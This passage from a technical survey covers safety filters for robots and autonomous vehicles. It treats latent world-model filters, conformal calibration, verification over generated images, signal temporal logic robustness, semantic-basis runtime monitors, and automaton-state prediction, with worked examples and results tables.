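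The first design trains a classifier on the latent values of an existing world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels that only the filter uses. Each filter's threshold is calibrated to δ = 2% from 598 hazards. Since 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98, which rounds down to 11, the threshold is the 11th-lowest score.

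| | Existing world model | Labels in world-model training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

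All three filters accept about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the first accepts 15% of the hazards that the block causes. The bound applies to the average over all hazards, most of which involve walls, so a filter can meet it while missing many hazards of a rarer type. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter never made the right decision for both scenes. The separate encoder's filter did in 86% of pairs.

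The refusal rates in the table are much lower than the overlaps because the trained classifiers can make different decisions within a cell and may miss 2% of hazards. The rates also depend on how easily a classifier can use its input. When the same small classifier received the true state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder.

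The 2% guarantee applies to random actions like those in the log. A planner proposes different actions, so exchangeability may fail when the filter is in use. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave that case to future work, and their results come from a single environment and world model.

### Adapting to errors during use

A world model may also become less accurate after calibration, for example on a slippery floor. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that latent filters can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. Their method trains several prediction networks and treats situations where they strongly disagree as unsafe. This check can miss errors that all the networks share.

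In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) instead measure the prediction error directly, by comparing the predicted latent value after each step with the one the encoder computes from the new image. From the errors so far, they choose a radius that should contain the next error most of the time. The filter then searches for the lowest V among all latent values within this radius of the next prediction, and uses that V to decide whether to intervene.

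The radius is the (1 − δ_t) quantile of past errors, where the working level δ_t starts at a target δ and changes after each prediction. With δ = 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each error outside the radius lowers δ_t by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and each error inside raises δ_t by 0.01. The two changes balance when one error in five falls outside. This long-run result follows from the update rule itself, so it doesn't need exchangeability.

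Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, since a very large one would include latent values that correspond to no real situation. They set the cap from calibration runs, which again requires the exchangeability assumption. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that at most 47% of the errors in a 100-step run fall outside the radius. For very long runs, the limit approaches 30%. The theorem limits only prediction errors. An error inside the radius can still lead to an accident if V is wrong, and a hazard that the encoder discards may cause no measurable error.

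In one test, a simulated car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Seo and colleagues' prediction networks still made similar predictions to one another, and the car hit an obstacle. With Cao and Bansal's method, the measured error rose and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot that threw a tomato into a trash can. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. In simulated arm tests with an altered world model, Seo and colleagues' method had the fewest failures but often left the robot stuck.

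*From Points to Sets* also checks a set of latent values, but calculates the worst case exactly instead of searching for it. The set of possible states is a zonotope, a convex shape that generalizes a box, and bound propagation carries it through the encoder. A simple formula gives the lowest value of a linear barrier on the resulting set. For example, if the latent value is (0.5, 0.3) and each coordinate may be off by 0.1, the barrier z1 − z2 is 0.2 at the center but 0 in the worst case.

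In the quadrotor test described earlier, 4.1% of 3,324 such checks were positive at the center but negative somewhere in the set. With a fixed safety margin, only two of five passages were safe, because one barrier needed a margin that was on average 12 times as large as another's. However, the measured latent-model error was too large for the paper's theorem to guarantee safety for the real quadrotor. The encoder also received a state of 16 numbers, not images.

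### Verifying over generated images

Applying the same idea to images requires a set of images that contains everything the camera might show. Allowing a small change to every pixel covers sensor noise but not a new viewpoint. An image generator, a network that turns a few latent numbers into an image, can describe changes in viewpoint. Connecting its output to an image-based controller makes the two networks a single function from latent numbers to an action. A verifier can then bound the action over a range of latent numbers and, given equations for the robot's motion, determine where the robot could go next.

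In this approach, the latent space defines the images that the proof covers, rather than replacing the state of the system. The proof therefore doesn't cover images that the generator can't produce. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, explain how this can mislead. If a generator never draws eyeglasses, for instance, a verifier may report that eyeglasses don't affect a face classifier. They also point out that analyzing the generator and the classifier together takes so much computation that earlier work was limited to small networks.

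One method verifies image classifiers, not controllers, and avoids passing the latent set through a generator. It splits the classifier into early layers, which extract features from the image, and final layers, which make the decision. An invertible encoder maps the features to a latent space. The user specifies a set in that space, such as the line between two encoded images or a range of values for a coordinate trained to represent an object's pose. The verifier maps this set back to features and checks only the final layers. A decoder turns counterexamples into images for people to inspect, but the decoder's quality doesn't affect the verification result.

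If the early layers give two different images the same features, the classifier must also give them the same label. This merging is harmless here because the method only checks whether the classifier's output stays the same. It is dangerous for a safety filter, which has to distinguish situations in the world.

Hanspal and Lomuscio's method doesn't guarantee that the latent set contains every real image of the intended variation. They acknowledge this and estimate the coverage from samples.

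A safety proof for a controller could allow for the difference between real and generated images. Suppose every real image taken in a given state is within a distance d of some generated image for that state, and the controller has Lipschitz constant K. Then the controller's action on a real image differs from a verified action by at most K·d, and the proof can treat this difference as a disturbance. Finding d is difficult. Conformal calibration could give a value that holds with high probability for new images taken under the same conditions, but a value calibrated on clear days would not be guaranteed to hold for images taken in snow.

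## Monitoring many temporal formulas from one representation

Each filter for image-based systems guards against one kind of failure, but operators may need to check several temporal formulas, which can change between missions. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learned representation must retain for one encoder to serve a whole family of formulas. The method monitors runs as they happen and doesn't prove anything about runs in general.

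### Monitoring and proof

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and gives a verdict. Unlike a model checker, which needs a model of the system to examine all its runs, a monitor needs no model because it examines only one run. Its verdict applies only to that run.

The monitor's verdict can be true, false or inconclusive. For example, ¬p U init forbids a program from doing p before it calls an initialization function. If p comes first, the formula is false whatever happens later, and if the call comes first, it is true. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive. For □¬p, which says that p never happens, the verdict can never become true by watching a run, because a violation may still come at the next step, although a proof can establish the property.

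Hoxha and colleagues avoid inconclusive verdicts by using formulas about the past. "The robot kept clear of pedestrians for the last ten steps" is already true or false, though it does not cover what the robot will do next.

### Robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) has the same kind of operators as linear temporal logic, but adds time windows and gives each formula a number as well as a truth value. Each basic statement, or predicate, has a function h(x) that is non-negative exactly when the statement is true. The robustness ρ of a formula follows from these values:

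- "A and B" has the smaller of the two robustness values, and "A or B" has the larger.
- □[0,K] A, "A held throughout the last K steps", has the smallest value of A in that window.
- ◇[0,K] A, "A held at some point in the last K steps", has the largest.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 meter from pedestrians and come within 0.5 meters of a goal. Then the value of "clear" is the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus 1, and the value of "goal" is 0.5 minus the distance to the goal.

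| Steps ago | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| goal | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

For □[0,3] clear ∧ ◇[0,3] goal, the smallest clearance is 0.4 and the largest goal value is 0.2, so the robustness is 0.2.

Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, give two theorems about this number. The first is that a positive value means the run satisfies the formula and a negative value means it violates it. The second is that if the value is positive and every measured quantity changes by less than that amount at every step, the formula remains satisfied. Here, errors below 0.2 meters would not change the verdict. The tightened formulas of Fainekos and colleagues fix the margin in advance. When h measures the distance to a region's edge, shrinking every region by δ amounts to requiring a robustness of at least δ.

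### Predicate history and semantic basis

The most flexible representation is the predicate history, which stores every predicate's value at the present step and at each past step in the longest window. Three predicates over 50 past steps need 3 × 51 = 153 numbers. From these, a monitor can evaluate any formula over the predicates that contains no negations and looks back no more than 50 steps.

Much of this history is unnecessary if the formulas are known to come from a smaller family. Hoxha and colleagues fix a list of temporal building blocks, such as □[0,10] clear and ◇[0,50] goal, and allow any combination of them with "and" and "or". Their semantic basis stores one robustness value per building block, so three predicates, two windows, and both "always" and "eventually" take 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 numbers.

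A decoder computes a formula's robustness from the basis by looking up the values of the formula's building blocks and taking the minimum for every "and" and the maximum for every "or". This decoder is monotone, so raising an input never lowers the result, and 1-Lipschitz, so changing each input by at most e changes the result by at most e.

The decoder just described shows that the semantic basis is sufficient. Hoxha and colleagues prove that it is also minimal among representations that such decoders can read. Each building block is itself a formula in the family, so any representation that supports the whole family must determine every building block's value, and hence the whole basis. Two histories that the basis distinguishes therefore cannot lie in the same fiber of such a representation.

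The second half of the proof works for any decoders. The restriction matters because it keeps small errors small. Without it, one could pack all 12 numbers into a single number by interleaving their digits, but a tiny error in the packed number, say from 0.499999 to 0.500000, could change one of the unpacked values from almost 1 to 0. The restriction also rules out negations and differences, so a rule that compares two quantities, such as "the gap exceeds the braking distance", needs its own predicate.

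"Minimal" refers to information, so a minimal representation can have more coordinates than one that contains more information. For one predicate with the windows [0,1] and [0,2], the basis contains two minima and two maxima, while the history has only three values. The basis still contains less information, because the histories (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2), listed from the present backward, have the same basis values.

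This affects the experiments by Hoxha and colleagues, which use seven predicates and windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The history has 119 numbers and the basis has 70, but 63 are enough. For each predicate, the value two steps ago can replace the minimum and maximum over [0,2], because both can be computed from that value and the minimum and maximum over [0,1]. The decoders remain monotone and 1-Lipschitz.

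The choice of building blocks also limits which formulas can be evaluated from the basis. If the basis has only the windows [0,2] and [0,4], it doesn't give the exact value of "always clear over the last 3 steps", though the value for 4 steps is a lower bound. The basis can't determine order either, since a robot that visited A and then B may have the same basis values as one that visited B and then A.

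### One calibration for the whole family

The monitor has only images, so a network has to predict the basis, and its predictions contain errors. Conformal calibration turns these errors into a safety margin in four steps:

1. For each held-out episode, compare the predicted numbers with the true ones.
2. Record the largest overestimate, after dividing each error by a fixed scale for that number.
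3. Choose a radius C from these records, so that a new episode exceeds it with probability at most α.
4. When the monitor is in use, subtract C times the scale from every predicted number.

If no prediction exceeds the true value by more than the radius, subtracting the radius from each prediction gives a valid lower bound. Because the decoders are monotone, applying them to these bounds gives a valid lower bound for every formula they compute. For example, if the monitor predicts 0.9 for □clear and 0.6 for ◇goal and the radius is 0.5, the lower bounds are 0.4 and 0.1. The conjunction of the two formulas has a lower bound of 0.1, which is positive, so the monitor certifies it. With a radius of 0.7, the bound would be −0.1 and the verdict would be "uncertain".

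One calibration covers the whole family of formulas, without dividing α among them, because each episode contributes only its worst error. A weaker version of the guarantee uses each episode's error at a single random time and applies to a random time in a new episode. A stronger version uses the worst error in each episode and applies to every time in a new episode.

In their results table, though, Hoxha and colleagues use a smaller radius for each formula, based only on the errors in the numbers it uses. They can compute this radius from stored errors without new data or training. But the 90% confidence applies to each formula separately, so an operator who checks ten formulas may get at least one wrong bound much more than 10% of the time.

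### Calibrating before or after combining over time

Hoxha and colleagues compare the semantic-basis monitor with a rolling monitor, which predicts only the present value of each predicate and stores its past predictions. In their tests, the rolling monitor predicts 7 numbers per step instead of 70 and can evaluate any formula that the predicate history supports.

The rolling monitor calibrates its predictions before it combines them over time. Suppose the true clearances at three steps are 5, 4 and 1, and the predictions are 7, 4 and 1.1. The largest overestimate is 2, so the radius must be at least 2 to cover it, but the predicted minimum is only 0.1 above the true minimum. A longer window is more likely to contain a large error that has no effect on the result.

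The semantic-basis monitor predicts the minimum itself, and calibration measures the error in that prediction. But its task is harder because the encoder receives only the last four images and must predict minima over windows that reach back 16 steps. If a pedestrian came close ten steps ago, the network has to infer this from where everyone is now.

The rolling monitor can also be calibrated after combining, as in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), which uses the difference between a formula's predicted and true robustness as the score. In the example, the score would be 0.1 instead of 2. With equal scales, the score cannot exceed the worst overestimate, because the decoder is 1-Lipschitz. This method gives a separate radius for each formula, but so do the published results. Part of the gap between the two monitors may therefore come from the calibration and not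 from what they predict.

### Pedestrians and traffic

In the first test, a simulated robot crosses the paths of three pedestrians. The monitors receive 64 × 64 pixel overhead images, some degraded by fog, noise or compression. The second test uses 8.8-second scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Hoxha and colleagues drew overhead images from the recorded positions, so the monitors didn't have to process camera images.

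The table gives the radius for "enough clearance in front throughout the last K steps" at 90% confidence. Smaller is better.

| Test | K | Random time: semantic | Random time: rolling | Whole episode: semantic | Whole episode: rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 5.78 | 6.67 |
| Crossing | 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 5.82 | 6.67 |
| Crossing | 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 5.61 | 6.67 |
| Waymo | 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 5.96 | 4.27 |
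| Waymo | 4 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 6.36 | 4.27 |
| Waymo | 16 | 1.91 | 2.94 | 8.78 | 4.27 |

At the crossing, the rolling monitor has the smaller radius for the shortest window, but for the longest window the semantic-basis monitor's radius is a quarter of the rolling monitor's. With K = 16, the semantic-basis monitor certified 87% of timesteps, the rolling monitor 60%, and a simpler baseline that divides α among all the values in the window 36%.

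The whole-episode guarantee needs much larger radii. The rolling monitor's radius no longer depends on K, probably because the score already includes the worst error in the episode, so a longer window can't add a larger one. Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor again has the smaller radius on both benchmarks under this guarantee. Their figures show this for Waymo, but on the crossing benchmark the semantic-basis monitor has the smaller radius for every formula they list.

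The front-clearance rule held at practically every timestep in both tests, so a monitor that always output "safe" would have been right almost every time. This rule therefore shows only how cautious the bounds are. Rules that the vehicles sometimes broke are more informative. The next table shows three such rules from the Waymo test, each over the last four steps, with the random-time guarantee.

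| Share of timesteps where the rule held | Certified: semantic | Certified: rolling | Violations certified as safe: semantic | Violations certified as safe: rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85% | 72% | 32% | 10% |
| 62% | 33% | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| 40% | 21% | 14% | 2% | 0.3% |

For the first rule, the semantic-basis monitor certified almost a third of all violations as safe. This still satisfies the guarantee, because violations make up only 4% of timesteps, and a third of 4% is well below the permitted 10%. The calibrated filters in the maze had the same weakness. With the whole-episode guarantee, neither monitor certified any violation, but for the second rule they certified only 4% and 3% of timesteps.

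Both guarantees assume that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) adjusts the radius to allow for a difference between the distributions of calibration and new episodes.

### Predicates as distances in the latent space

The semantic basis requires someone to define each predicate by a formula and to supply its true values for training. Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, define predicates by example instead. In their embedding temporal logic, the user provides a reference image, and the predicate is true when the latent value z of the current image is close enough to the latent value z_ref of the reference:

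dist(z, z_ref) ≤ ε.

The temporal operators work as before. If ε is 0.41 and the distances over four steps are 0.33, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.43, the last step has a robustness of −0.02, so "always close to the reference" is false. Adding a predicate takes only another image and a threshold.

Monitoring depends on whether latent distance matches the intended meaning of the predicates. The sum encoder gives some safe and unsafe states the same latent value, so no threshold can separate them. The 2025 version does not guarantee that the predicates are correct.

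Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a partial guarantee in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. For each calibration run, they record the largest distance among the images where the predicate is actually true, then use conformal calibration to choose ε from these distances. With probability at least 1 − α, the predicate is then satisfied by every true instance in a new run.

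The guarantee doesn't limit false positives, and a huge ε would satisfy it trivially. It suits obstacles, since the monitor is unlikely to miss a real collision, but not goals, since a loose threshold makes the monitor report arrivals that never happened. The same asymmetry appeared when regions were carried into the latent space. A formula with several predicates also needs a separate calibration for each, and their error probabilities add up.

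Kapoor and colleagues tested the 2026 version on a simulated car, using the encoder from *AnySafe*. Calibrating for recall increased the share of goal images the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but reduced the share of correct detections from 87% to 79%. The monitor correctly identified the order of the phases in four of five recorded tasks with real robot arms. It failed on the fifth because the encoder's representations of the phases were too similar.

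### Tracking a formula's automaton

Some formulas depend on order, which no single image shows. A robot may have to fetch an egg and then go to a door, without ever touching lava on the way:

¬lava U (egg ∧ (¬lava U door)).

This is a shortened version of an example in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026). An automaton for the formula keeps track of what remains to be done:

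| Automaton state | What remains | Next event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | egg, then door, no lava | egg leads to 1, lava to "failed" | inconclusive |
| 1 | door, no lava | door leads to "done", lava to "failed" | inconclusive |
| done | nothing | none | true |
| failed | impossible to satisfy | none | false |

The automaton state summarizes everything about the past that matters for this formula. That state and the robot's current state are enough to choose the next action. Reed and colleagues' robot lacked this kind of memory in its two-goal task. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) gives a learning agent the remaining subgoals as part of its input, so the agent can handle formulas that didn't occur in training.

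Automata can become extremely large, and some requirements cannot be expressed by a finite automaton. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) therefore train a network to predict the probability that a run will satisfy the specification, given its history so far. A second network takes the first network's internal features as input and chooses the actions.

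A sufficiently accurate prediction provably identifies the automaton state. Suppose that two histories end in the same environment state, that different automaton states always have success probabilities more than 4ε apart, and that the network's predictions are off by at most ε. If the histories share an automaton state, both predictions are within ε of the same probability, so they differ by at most 2ε. If not, the predictions differ by more than 4ε − 2ε = 2ε. For example, if ε = 0.02 and the success probability is 0.3 before fetching the egg and 0.6 after, the gap of 0.3 exceeds the required 0.08.

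The assumption about the gap is demanding. Suppose a robot has to visit A and B in either order and stands halfway between them. It may have the same chance of success whether it has visited only A or only B, although the two cases require it to go in opposite directions. The gap can also close as the robot improves, because once it succeeds almost every time, both unfinished states have a success probability close to 1. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.01 allows at most 25 automaton states.

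In practice, the features can contain more than the predicted probability. Brozovich and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the automaton state from the predictor's hidden state. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time for both tasks with a simulated four-legged robot.

Another experiment used a task that no finite automaton can represent, in which an agent must complete one errand n times and then another errand n times, for any n. The classifier was right 94% of the time, with large differences between training runs. Four of five training runs reached n = 9 and the fifth stopped at n = 1, while a method with an automaton that counted to 15 reached n = 2. If all 137 of that automaton's states could occur at one location, the theorem would require predictions accurate to within 0.2 percentage points.

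Unlike the semantic basis, these features come from training on one specification. A new controller trained for a related task with a frozen predictor earned a reward of 0.098, compared with 0.108 when both networks learned the task from scratch. The classifier's accuracy is also an average, with no bound on individual errors. A run in the first robot task has 675 steps, so at 99.6% accuracy the classifier would misclassify the automaton state at two or three steps in a typical run.
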